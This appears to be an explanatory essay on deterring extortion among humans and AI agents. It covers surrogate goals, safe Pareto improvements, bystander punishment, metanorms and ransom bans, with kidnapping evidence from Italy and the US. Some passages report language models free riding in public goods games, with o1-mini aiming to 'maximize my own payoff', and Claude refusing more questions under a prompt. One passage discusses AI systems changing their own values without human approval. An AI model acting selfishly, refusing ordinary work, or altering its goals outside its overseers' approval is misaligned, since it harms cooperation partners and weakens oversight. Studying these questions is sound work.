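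Some decision theorists hope to avoid this with "updateless" agents, which follow the policy they would have chosen before learning about their situation. DiGiovanni replies that two such agents would each ignore the other's demands. They would be playing Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but thinks these arguments don't guarantee it.

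Refusal also fails against a threatener who wants to do the harm anyway, and it may provoke some who don't. Baumann warns in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) that a commitment never to give in makes threateners worse off, so they may punish agents that make one to discourage others from doing the same. The punishment would harm whatever those agents care about most.

Deciding what to refuse is also difficult. If a boulder rolls towards Bob's car, he should swerve, because refusing to swerve wouldn't make boulders less likely to roll towards him. Alice therefore gains if she can make her threat seem equally unaffected by his refusal, for example by sending an employee who has no authority to change her terms. Bob can respond by ignoring any boulder that someone set rolling to influence him, but then he has to know where it came from. Similarly, he would be unwise to ignore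 a bank that says it will repossess his house unless he pays the mortgage, since the bank would repossess it for its own benefit.

### Giving in some of the time

A softer policy is to give in as often as possible without making the threat worthwhile. Samin's *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* takes the idea from a story by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and explains it with the ultimatum game. Suppose Alice proposes how to split $10 and Bob considers $5 each fair. If she offers him $4 and keeps $6, he accepts with probability slightly below 5/6. Bob still gets $4 most of the time, but Alice gets slightly less than $5 on average, so she would have done better to offer an even split.

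Samin applies the same rule to a game of Chicken in which a crash costs each driver 100 points. A driver who forces the other to swerve gets 5, and a fair arrangement would give each of them 2. Against an opponent who has committed to driving straight, Samin recommends swerving 97% of the time. The opponent then averages 1.85 points, less than the fair 2, and the cars crash 3% of the time, rather than every time as they would if the driver never swerved.

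This works well because a crash is so bad for the threatener. In the button example, Alice makes no profit on average if Bob's chance of paying is at most c/(D + c), where D is her $1,000 demand and c is what pressing the button costs her.

| Cost to Alice of pressing the button | Highest chance of payment that leaves her no profit | Bob's average loss if she threatens anyway |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | about 5% | about $9,571 |
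| $500 | 33% | $7,000 |
| $5,000 | 83% | $2,500 |
| $9,000 | 90% | $1,900 |

If the threatener loses little by carrying out the threat, giving in some of the time is almost the same as never giving in. Samin recommends refusing outright if the target knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs, which could be common among agents with unfamiliar values.

The obvious objection is that some threats still get carried out. Samin expects few threats, because a threatener who understands the policy will see that it loses by making one. But that depends on the threatener choosing its policy in response to the target's, an assumption DiGiovanni questions. If the threat is to destroy the world, a 3% chance that it is carried out is also far too high to accept as routine.

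Repeated offers create another loophole. Alice could offer Bob $1 out of $10, which he accepts about half the time, and propose an even split whenever he refuses. She would average about $7. Bob can prevent this by refusing to reopen talks, but then he loses deals in which Alice had an honest reason to improve her offer.

### Deflecting threats with a surrogate goal

Another approach, called surrogate goals, accepts that Bob may face threats and tries to make them harmless if carried out. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann's post named it.

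Suppose Bob lets an AI agent run his business, and Alice threatens the agent that she will spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and she goes ahead, she wastes $100 and damages his business. Before anyone threatens the agent, Bob can guard against this by making it care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same to carry out and is just as likely to work, but Bob loses nothing if the agent refuses and she burns the money.

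Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $200 and earn Alice $200, and that the advertisements would cost him $1,000 in lost business.

| What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in to either threat | +$200 | −$200 |
| The agent refuses and Alice runs the advertisements | −$100 | −$1,000 |
| The agent refuses and Alice burns $100 | −$100 | $0 |

If the agent gives in 80% of the time, Alice expects to gain $140 from either threat. Bob's expected loss falls from $360 to $160. Alice has no reason to punish him for the change, because it costs her nothing.

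She also has no reason to prefer burning the money, so Bob may want to give her one. He could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to the advertising threat, but this could backfire if she has never heard of surrogate goals. Or he could choose a surrogate threat that is slightly easier for her to carry out. Bob may not know how hard each threat would be for a particular threatener to carry out, so he may need a generous margin. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* treats this uncertainty as one of two main obstacles.

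The margin raises the amount the target pays in a deal. Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) estimates this payment with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If executing the threat would cost the target T and the threatener C, and α measures the threat's credibility from 0 to 1, the target pays α(T − C)/2. With T at $1,000, C at $100 and α at one half, the payment is $225. Making the surrogate threat $40 cheaper for Alice to carry out raises the payment by $10, which seems a small price for avoiding $1,000 of damage.

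Choosing the goal is harder. Baumann's original example is an agent that comes to hate platinum spheres exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres don't occur naturally, so the goal shouldn't interfere with anything else the agent does. But if platinum became much cheaper, threatening to make a sphere would become more attractive. If platinum became scarce, threateners might return to the original target. A threatener might also combine the two threats to make a bigger one. Baumann suggests a goal that can absorb bigger threats, such as hating larger spheres more.

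The agent must also convince threateners that it really hates the sphere, but once it really hates the sphere, it would prefer to keep this secret. An AI system could avoid this problem if its makers built in the goal from the start and others could inspect it. Goals that several agents share are harder to protect this way. A threat to kill one person also puts pressure on that person's relatives, so a surrogate that only the person cares about would be a weaker target than the original.

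### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) illustrate the concept with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. If both send armies to claim it, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one makes a demand, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

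The countries can agree to send their leaders without armies. A clash between two unarmed leaders is harmless and is worth 1 to each country, but both governments instruct their commissions to treat it as though it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same choices with the same apparent payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. Whenever they would have started a war, the countries now get 1 each. Nobody had to predict how likely war was or agree on who deserved the desert. (Each country's instruction applies only if the other gives the matching one, since otherwise either could profit by sending an army.)

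In the advertising example, Alice keeps the same chance of winning, and only the damage from failure changes. The argument assumes that delegates play games with the same structure in the same way, and that they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does.

Agents can also change what happens after talks fail. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that bargain as usual but, if they reach no agreement, each propose a less destructive outcome and accept it if the proposals match. For instance, two armies could agree to honour the result of a simulated war.

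Payments make such improvements possible in more situations. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give a version of Chicken in which each player loses 9 points in a crash. If only one player swerves, that player gets 1 point and the other gets 5. By committing to joint actions and transfers, the players can move every outcome halfway towards 5 points each. Each then loses only 2 in a crash, and if only one swerves, that player gets 3 while the other still gets 5. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe improvements much more common and larger than earlier methods did.

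Agents may refuse an agreement that could benefit them all. If Bob knows that a breakdown in talks will be harmless, he may bargain harder, much as insured drivers may take more risks. Alice would then do better to refuse the arrangement. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore wants each agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about what agents believe, each would choose to join, and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded everything. But those results also require agents to verify what others would have done in different circumstances, which may be difficult, and agents might disagree about which safe improvement to adopt.

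It may be too late for Bob's agent to add a surrogate goal if it has already bound itself to refuse or to demand a fixed share. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that AI developers could accidentally rule out surrogate goals, for example by strictly forbidding a system to change its values without human approval. Under that rule, the system couldn't add a surrogate goal if a war had killed the people who could approve the change.

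### Tests on language models

Oesterheld and four colleagues tested in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* whether language models could treat the two kinds of threat alike. They used GPT-4 to draft 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent firm tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours. In another version of the scenario, the firm threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times to estimate how often a model gave in, and compared four methods:

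- a simple prompt that explained the surrogate goal and asked the model to adopt it
- fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples, so that it answered burning threats as it had previously answered ordinary ones
- a three-step procedure in which the model detected a burning threat, rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and then answered that threat in a fresh conversation
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting

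The fresh conversation matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless to its user might be less willing to give in. The researchers also checked whether models apply the surrogate goal too broadly, using 1,216 situations in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. An agent that campaigned against artists who burn banknotes, for instance, would be applying it too broadly.

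| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Average change in behaviour when nobody made a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | much the worst | just over 5 percentage points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | closest | about 9 points |
| Three-step procedure, with or without fine-tuning | close second | at most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure also barely changed responses to ordinary threats, and had little or no effect on general ability. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on standard tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. The researchers favour the three-step procedure.

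The models are old. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions date from November 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from March 2024. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step procedure produced answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models may well follow the instructions better, but they may also respond differently to threats.

The researchers had to shape those habits before testing. Some models tended never to give in, which would have made matching the two responses trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats. So the prompts told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore silly ones. The experiment shows that a model can treat burning money like a real harm. But it had no threatener that could choose what to threaten, so it doesn't show that an extortioner would notice and switch to the harmless threat.

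### What the threatener keeps

Even if Bob's surrogate goal works perfectly, Alice still expects $140. Baumann acknowledges that surrogate goals don't stop targets from losing resources or malicious agents from growing stronger. Resources will keep moving from Bob to Alice, and any selection among values will continue, though with less destruction.

Surrogate goals could make extortion easier under some bans. A ban that listed severe harms would probably not mention burning one's own money or making platinum spheres, so Alice could lawfully threaten to do either. The list would also have to include the surrogates, and agents might not want to reveal all of them.

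Bob could try combining the two defences, as Baumann suggests, by adopting a surrogate goal before committing to refuse, so that any punishment for refusing falls on the surrogate. But if Bob's agent starts refusing because burned money doesn't really hurt him, Alice can go back to threatening his business. She accepts the substitute only while it works as well as the original threat. If the agent keeps giving in 80% of the time, deterring her would still require an expected penalty of more than $140.

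## Who would pay to punish threats made against others?

Bob may be too weak to punish Alice on his own, so deterring her may take help from other agents.

Suppose ten bystanders have watched Alice extort Bob. Each sees a 30% chance that she will demand $1,000 from them too, and expects to pay if she does. Punishing her now would prevent these demands, which is worth $300 to each bystander and $3,000 to all ten. The punishment would cost $1,000 in total, however the bystanders split it.

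| Who punishes Alice | Gain to each bystander who pays | Gain to each who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | none pay | $0 |
| One alone | −$700 | $300 |
| Four together | $50 | $300 |
| Nine together | $189 | $300 |
| All ten | $200 | none abstain |

Sharing the cost is much better for everyone than doing nothing, but each bystander does best if the others pay. This is second-order free riding, which means benefiting from the punishment of wrongdoers while leaving others to do the punishing. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishers as providing a public good that people can exploit by behaving well themselves but never punishing anyone. The problem disappears if one bystander has enough at stake. A rich trader who expected to lose $1,500 to Alice would punish her without help from the other nine.

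### Punishing those who fail to punish

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested that agents could also punish free riders, who leave the punishing to others. Axelrod simulated twenty agents that had regular chances to cheat. An agent that cheated gained 3 points, and each of the others lost 1. Any agent that saw the cheating could punish it, which took 9 points from the cheat and 2 from the punisher. Agents that scored well left more copies in the next generation. Because punishers lost points, agents that overlooked cheating tended to do better, and then cheating became safe.

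Axelrod then added a "metanorm", a norm about enforcing other norms. An agent that saw another overlook cheating could take 9 points from that agent, again by giving up 2 of its own. In all five runs of 100 generations, agents punished reliably and cheating became rare.

*Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) ran the same model 1,000 times for up to a million generations, and the norm usually collapsed in the end. Once agents had become very cautious, they cheated only when almost nobody would notice. An agent that did notice could ignore the offence with little risk of being punished for it, because in the model a failure to punish is exactly as likely to be seen as the offence itself. Forgiving agents therefore gained a small advantage, punishment declined, and cheating returned. Raising the reward for cheating from 3 points to 10 made the norm more stable, because more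 frequent cheating exposed the agents that failed to punish it.

Galan and Izquierdo also cut the points that the second kind of punishment takes from both the punisher and the punished to a tenth, which they thought more realistic, and the norm collapsed quickly. Another weakness is that a single trait in the model determines how often an agent punishes cheats and how often it punishes free riders. If the two could vary separately, an agent could save points by punishing only the cheats, and the metanorm would need a further norm to support it.

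To enforce a metanorm against extortion, agents would need to know who else had learned of Alice's threat and done nothing. That is difficult if most extortion victims pay quietly, and bystanders can always say they never heard about the threat.

Metanorms work equally well for bad rules. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) showed that if agents punish both rule-breakers and those who fail to punish them, almost any behaviour can become stable, even if it benefits nobody in the group. Suppose twenty agents each pay Alice $100 a year. Anyone who refuses loses $300 to penalties from the others, and so does anyone who won't help to punish a refusal. Each agent then does best to pay, although all twenty would be better off if they stopped together. Since nobody refuses, no penalties are imposed and enforcement costs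 nothing. This kind of enforcement could sustain a ban on extortion or a custom of paying tribute, and which one the agents end up with may depend on which came first.

### Boycotts among strangers

Refusing to deal with Alice may take fewer resources than attacking her. The economist Michihiro Kandori studied this kind of penalty in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) and showed that a community can sustain cooperation even if its members know only what has happened to them. As Wolitzky explains in *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), strangers meet in random pairs each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone cooperates at first, but a player who meets a defector defects from then on. Defection therefore spreads until it reaches the people whom the original defector will meet. If players are patient enough, this prospect deters them from defecting.

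The punishers in this scheme make no immediate sacrifice, because defecting always earns more in a single round. A patient player might still want to keep cooperating to slow the spread of defection, but Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 how to adjust the strategies to prevent this. However, the scheme punishes everyone for one player's offence, and it is fragile. Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky considered players who each have a small chance of always defecting. In a large enough population, the average player then does hardly better than if everybody defected, however patient the players are. A few committed extortioners could have the same effect on agents that relied on this scheme.

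Kandori's second result is more promising. If each agent carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community updates these labels systematically, it can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone. Agents could then boycott Alice specifically. Some would give up profitable trade with her, but an agent that broke the boycott could lose its own good label. Everyone would need access to the labels and a reason to trust them, and false accusations would undermine that trust.

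Ratings on sites such as eBay work in a similar way, and Wolitzky describes two of their problems. One is that members with bad ratings can rejoin under new names. Sites can discourage this by making newcomers trade on worse terms until they build up a record, although this also penalizes honest newcomers. The other problem is retaliation. Buyers and sellers on eBay used to rate each other, and data from 2006 and 2007 suggest that sellers often answered a bad rating with one of their own, so cheated buyers had a reason to keep quiet. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers bad ratings. Alice's other victims might also keep quiet about her for fear of retaliation, which could be far worse than a bad rating.

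### Waiting until enough others join

Bystanders could also agree to act only if enough of them are willing. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models groups of 18 in which members can give up some of their payoff to signal that they are prepared to punish free riders. If enough members signal, they punish together. Otherwise, they hold back and lose only the payoff they gave up to signal.

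The model also assumes that punishing gets cheaper as more bystanders take part. In the main version, doubling the number of punishers cuts each one's cost to a quarter. If punishing Alice would cost one bystander $1,000, it would cost two $250 each and four $62.50 each. Any two bystanders would then gain by acting together, as long as neither could count on someone else to take their place.

Second-order free riding persists in this model. Punishers do better than free riders only in groups with exactly the minimum number of punishers, because those are the only groups in which each one makes a difference. But such groups can be common enough to keep some punishers in the population, alongside others who cooperate without punishing. With a minimum of four punishers out of 18, groups achieved about two thirds of the gains that a higher minimum would have brought. A ban on extortion might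 likewise survive with only a minority of agents taking on the burden of enforcing it.

Getting started is harder because the first few punishers are usually alone and spend resources on signals that lead to nothing. Punishers can spread from small numbers if cooperation is very valuable, the minimum number needed to punish is low, and agents of the same type meet somewhat more often than chance would predict. The signals also have to be honest. If signalling took too few resources, an agent could falsely signal that it is willing to punish, trigger the punishment, and leave the others to carry it out.

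### What human bystanders do

People sometimes pay to punish on behalf of strangers even when they have nothing to gain. In 2004 the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published a series of experiments with students in Zurich. In one, Player A had 100 points and could give up to 50 of them to Player B, who had none. Player C, an observer with 50 points, could then spend points to punish A, who lost three points for each one C spent. The players were anonymous and played only once, for real money.

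For each amount below half that A could give, about 60% of the 22 observers punished A. If A gave nothing, observers spent 14 points on average, which reduced A's total by 42. A still kept 58 points, so giving nothing was more profitable than an equal split, which would have left A with 50.

The observers did better in a version based on the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players could keep 10 points or pass them to the other, and the experimenters tripled any points passed. Among 24 observers, 46% punished a player who kept the points after the other had passed theirs. The average fine was 10 points, which cancelled out the gain from keeping the points. When both players kept their points, only 21% of observers punished them, and the average fine was under 2 points. This could matter for a ban on extortion, because bystanders may see little reason to help a victim who has also made threats.

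Fehr and Fischbacher also compared observers with victims. For every 10 points that A withheld, A lost about 14 if the victim punished, but only about 6 if an observer did.

These experiments show that many people are willing to punish, but the setup left out two of the main difficulties. Each offender faced only one possible punisher, so nobody could leave the punishing to someone else, and the offender couldn't retaliate.

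In *Reciprocity, weak or strong?*, Guala (2012) doubts that costly punishment by individuals matters much outside the laboratory. Guala finds no evidence that small egalitarian societies use it to enforce cooperation. Historical communities usually relied instead on institutions that coordinated punishment and made it less burdensome.

Casari (2012), in *Weak reciprocity alone cannot explain peer punishment*, replied that field evidence is hard to interpret and that concern for others probably plays some part in real communities too. One difficulty with field evidence is that an effective penalty will rarely be needed, so observers may seldom see it. Other critics argued that people in societies without courts do discipline those who fail to cooperate, even though this often leaves them worse off. But some commentators added that outsiders in these societies seem especially reluctant to get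 involved in serious conflicts. Guala's positive claim seems sound either way, and it fits the model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, who cite evidence that real communities use gossip to agree on a punishment before anyone acts.

### What language models do

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether language models would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each copy also chose between a group without sanctions and a group whose members could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

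| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments for each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, in a 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The models trained to reason at length before answering generally contributed less than the others. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that giving nothing would "maximize my own payoff". Even the most cooperative models rarely punished anyone and relied on rewards instead, whereas humans mostly punished.

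Rewards are a poor substitute for penalties in deterring extortion. A penalty that deters Alice completely never has to be carried out. But if she expects to make $700 from a threat, a reward for not making it has to exceed $700, and she can ask for it again next month, so paying her is very close to giving in.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far more capable. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues got similar results for Llama and o1-mini when they varied the rules and presented the game as a story. But *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), a review of such work, points out that their prompts told the models they were playing a public goods game, which a model would probably recognise from its training data. The models may have been repeating what was written there about such games.

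Newer experiments use different designs, but they don't suggest that language models have become good at punishing. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared players simulated by language models with human players from an earlier study. The option to punish raised the humans' final-round contributions by about twelve tokens but lowered the models' by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. The more generous simulated players also received more of the punishment.

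In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules their own society should have. None of the 30 discussions produced a rule requiring agents to punish each other at a loss to themselves. The agents preferred penalties that an overseer or the simulation itself would impose. Guala says human communities do roughly the same, but the agents' choice was easy because they didn't have to give up anything to support the overseer.

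Other models do punish, though not always well. *Outraged AI* (2025) put language models in the observer's position in a 60-trial version of Fehr and Fischbacher's game, and according to its subtitle, they "prioritise emotion over cost". *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which Claude agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher as a result, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. It also reports that Horiguchi and colleagues saw language models develop metanorms like Axelrod's. But when the prompts made agents very bold and vengeful, two of the ten runs ended with nearly everyone cheating and agents punishing those who punished cheats. The agents seem to have regarded the punishers as troublemakers.

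None of these experiments involved extortion, so they are only indirect evidence about it. But they suggest that a willingness to enforce rules won't appear automatically as models become better at reasoning. Developers may have to train it in, and may find it hard to get the amount right.

### What would be different for advanced agents

Advanced agents might keep better records than humans do. Wolitzky explains that large groups can't rely on punishing everyone together unless their members are implausibly patient, so they need information about each individual. A shared record could list who made threats, who helped punish them, and who kept trading with the offender. Labels and metanorms both depend on this information. A record helps much less with a threat that only Alice and Bob know about, unless Bob can report it safely.

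The ten bystanders could share the cost through a binding contract under which each pays $100 towards punishing Alice, but only if all ten sign. An agent that refused to sign would lose its own $200 gain, so it couldn't free ride. Nobody would need costly signals to show that they will pay either, because the contract binds the signatories to pay.

But then a single stubborn agent could block the plan. The bystanders could require only four signatures, at $250 each, but everyone would prefer to be one of the six who pay nothing. A free rider could also commit never to sign, in the hope that others would have to. If seven did this, the remaining three would each have to pay $333 to save $300, so Alice would go unpunished.

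Differences in values could make matters worse. If Alice threatens only animals, and only one of the ten bystanders cares about them, the other nine gain nothing by stopping her. There is some evidence that people have a similar problem. In a study of rural Kenya cited by Wolitzky, Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty found that school committees in ethnically diverse areas put less pressure on parents who hadn't paid their fees, and that the schools had less money. They attribute this to people being able to impose social sanctions within a group, where they share information and depend on each other, but not across groups. Agents with different values might avoid this if they traded with each other a lot, since each would then have something to withhold.

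The most serious difficulty is a threatener that can retaliate. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles assume that a heavily outnumbered target of punishment is unlikely to hurt anyone. Suppose Alice can do $500 of damage to every agent that helps to punish her. Even if all ten bystanders share the cost of punishing her, each loses $600 to save $300. If she can do only $500 of damage in total, each loses an average of $150 and still comes out ahead. Outnumbering her therefore protects the punishers only if her capacity to retaliate is limited. That limit may not hold for an AI system that can copy an attack at almost no cost, or for a threat to something that all the punishers need. A later paper, *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014), considers free riders who can fight back and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

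Alice might not have to retaliate against everyone. She could promise to attack only the first agent that moved against her, and each bystander would then wait for another to go first. Agents could avoid this problem if they were able to bind themselves to act at the same moment, which most human bystanders can't do.

Bystanders could also pay specialists to take the risk of punishing for them. *Sustaining Cooperation*, which models both specialised enforcers and punishment by the whole community, predicts that societies with better enforcement technology should rely on the specialists. In the model, ordinary members keep cooperating after one of them cheats, because enforcers would be less willing to punish if they expected less cooperation in future. If the prediction also holds for advanced agents, they would do better to hire enforcers than to rely on bystanders. They would still have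 to share the cost, but a missed payment is much easier to notice than a failure to act on a threat that nobody else saw.

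## What happens when victims are forbidden to pay?

Punishing Alice means finding her and risking her retaliation. A government that can't reach her may still be able to forbid Bob to pay. The argument for a ban is that each victim does best by paying, but every payment makes the next threat look more profitable. Bob can promise never to pay, but once Alice threatens him, he will want to break that promise. If the law prevents him from paying, she has less reason to threaten him.

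Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, gives an example of what can happen without such a rule. In 1969 guerrillas in Brazil kidnapped the American ambassador, and the government released 15 prisoners to get him back. The next year guerrillas kidnapped the German ambassador and then the Swiss ambassador, and the government released 40 prisoners for the first and 70 for the second.

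A ban has to overcome Bob's interest in paying. In the button example, paying $1,000 saves him $10,000, so a fine would deter him only if it cost him more than $9,000 on average. If the authorities discover 30% of payments, the fine must exceed $30,000, which is three times everything he owns. It may be easier to take away his means of paying, for example by freezing his bank account.

A ban on paying makes anyone who still gets threatened worse off. Suppose every victim would pay without the ban and refuses under it. If Alice demands a tenth of the damage she threatens and always carries out her threat after a refusal, a victim who refuses loses ten times as much as one who pays. Victims as a group are then better off only if the ban prevents more than 90% of threats.

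| Demand as a share of the threatened damage | Threats the ban must prevent if threateners always carry them out | Threats the ban must prevent if they carry out half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 90% | over 80% |
| 25% | over 75% | over 50% |
| 50% | over 50% | any reduction is enough |

These figures leave out what threateners do with the money, and including it would strengthen the case for a ban. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom paid to terrorists as the number of AK-47s it would buy.

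The ban can work even if some victims secretly pay. Pressing the button costs Alice $500, so she loses money on average if fewer than a third of her targets pay. But a ransomware gang loses almost nothing by leaving a victim's files locked. If an attack costs $100 and the demand is $10,000, the gang profits on average if more than one victim in a hundred pays.

### Italy's freeze on family assets

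Italy had one of the world's worst kidnapping problems in the 1970s and 1980s. Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, count 688 ransom kidnappings between 1968 and 2012, 511 of them between 1974 and 1984. The 'Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria in the far south, probably carried out about two thirds of the 654 cases they examine in detail. Its gangs often seized people in the rich north and hid them in the Calabrian mountains.

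Before March 1991, magistrates could choose whether to freeze a family's assets during a kidnapping. A new law that month required them to freeze the assets of the victim and close relatives. It also restricted insurance against kidnapping.

Kidnapping in Italy had largely disappeared by the late 1990s, but much of the fall came before the new law. Gangs kidnapped an average of 46 people a year between 1974 and 1984, but only 102 in the whole of the following decade. Even if all 102 were kidnapped before the law, the rate would already have fallen to about 16 a year. This timing doesn't fit very well with the view of some observers that the law deserved much of the credit, or with that of Wright, who wrote about ransom bargaining from first-hand experience and attributed a large fall in Italian kidnappings to policy reforms.

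Barbieri and Mete therefore consider the law a "weak explanatory factor". They think several other things made kidnapping less attractive. Drug trafficking offered more money for less risk. By the 1980s a small number of families in one part of Calabria did most of the kidnapping, which made them more efficient but also easier to investigate. Convicted kidnappers lost prison privileges unless they cooperated. At Luino, in the north, security forces killed all four members of a gang before a planned kidnapping.

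They put particular weight on politics and use the case of Cesare Casella to explain why. A gang kidnapped Casella in Pavia in January 1988 and demanded eight billion lire (roughly eight million euros in today's money). His family paid one billion that August, but the gang called this a first instalment and asked for more. A magistrate then froze the relatives' bank accounts, although the law didn't yet require it. Casella's mother went to Calabria and appeared in chains in the main square of Locri, which made the case a national scandal and embarrassed a government that was already losing support. On Christmas Eve 1989 armed police ambushed the men who came to collect a second ransom and captured one of them. Casella escaped five weeks later, after 743 days in captivity.

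Ransom payments in Italy probably continued after 1991. Barbieri and Mete suspect that officials went on secretly paying intermediaries, and stopped only when the gangs were already giving up kidnapping. They admit that anyone is unlikely to find documents that prove this. If they are right, Italy never really tested what happens when nobody pays.

The record is strong evidence that the 1991 law didn't cause most of the decline in kidnappings, but it doesn't show that freezing assets was useless. Magistrates had already been freezing assets in some cases for years, so the law may have been a smaller change than it appears. The law may also have helped stop the last few gangs. Italy was changing its penalties for kidnapping and murder over the same decades, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one measure.

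### Shorter captivity

A freeze on the family's assets could also shorten the hostage's captivity. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) models a kidnapper who decides each day whether to accept the family's offer, wait for a better one, or give up. Waiting makes sense while offers are rising quickly, as the family grows more desperate and finds buyers for its property. A freeze should slow this rise and lead the kidnapper to settle earlier.

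They tested the idea on 134 kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010, which lasted 57 days on average. They say in their introduction that policies against paying led to significantly shorter captivity, but their results are more mixed. In the main analysis, captivity was about 11% more likely to end on any given day after the 1991 law than before it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they allowed for a long-term trend towards longer kidnappings, it was about three times as likely to end on any given day after the law. Captivity after 1991 tended to be either very short or very long, and the long cases lasted about 200 days.

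Detotto and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Some families and kidnappers settled within a few days, before the authorities could freeze any assets. Others had to borrow secretly from friends, which took longer. On this account, the law shortened some captivities by hurrying families into paying, although a payment ban is meant to prevent payment.

Only about 17 of the 134 kidnappings came after the law, so a few unusual cases could change the result. The sample also leaves out 28 kidnappings in which the hostage died. It therefore can't show whether hostages were more likely to die when their families couldn't pay.

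### Do governments that refuse protect their citizens?

The American policy of making no concessions to terrorists dates from March 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum. One of its demands was the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon said publicly that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and the kidnappers killed both diplomats within hours. The policy is weaker than a payment ban because it restricts only the government. American families and companies have often paid ransoms, and the government has generally not interfered. Britain also refuses to make concessions, but several continental European governments reportedly pay ransoms.

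Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, provide the strongest evidence that giving in encourages more kidnapping. They divided countries into three groups by how often kidnappers won concessions, and used a statistical model to find when the rate of kidnapping changed. They estimate that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013.

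New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by contrast, finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. Its list of 1,185 Western hostages includes 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, at the US military academy at West Point, likewise found little evidence that jihadist groups chose victims by nationality; kidnappers often seem to take whichever foreigners they can find.

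| Study | What it compares | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt and colleagues | Rates of kidnapping over time in three groups of countries, 1978–2013 | Concessions encourage more kidnappings |
| Loertscher and Milton | Nationalities of Westerners taken by jihadist groups, 2001–2015 | Little sign that kidnappers choose by nationality |
| New America | Nationalities and fates of Western hostages, 2001–2016 | No clear link between policy and numbers taken |
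| Jenkins | Case histories since 1969, and 356 kidnappings of Americans, 1970–2016 | Little sign that refusing deters kidnappers |

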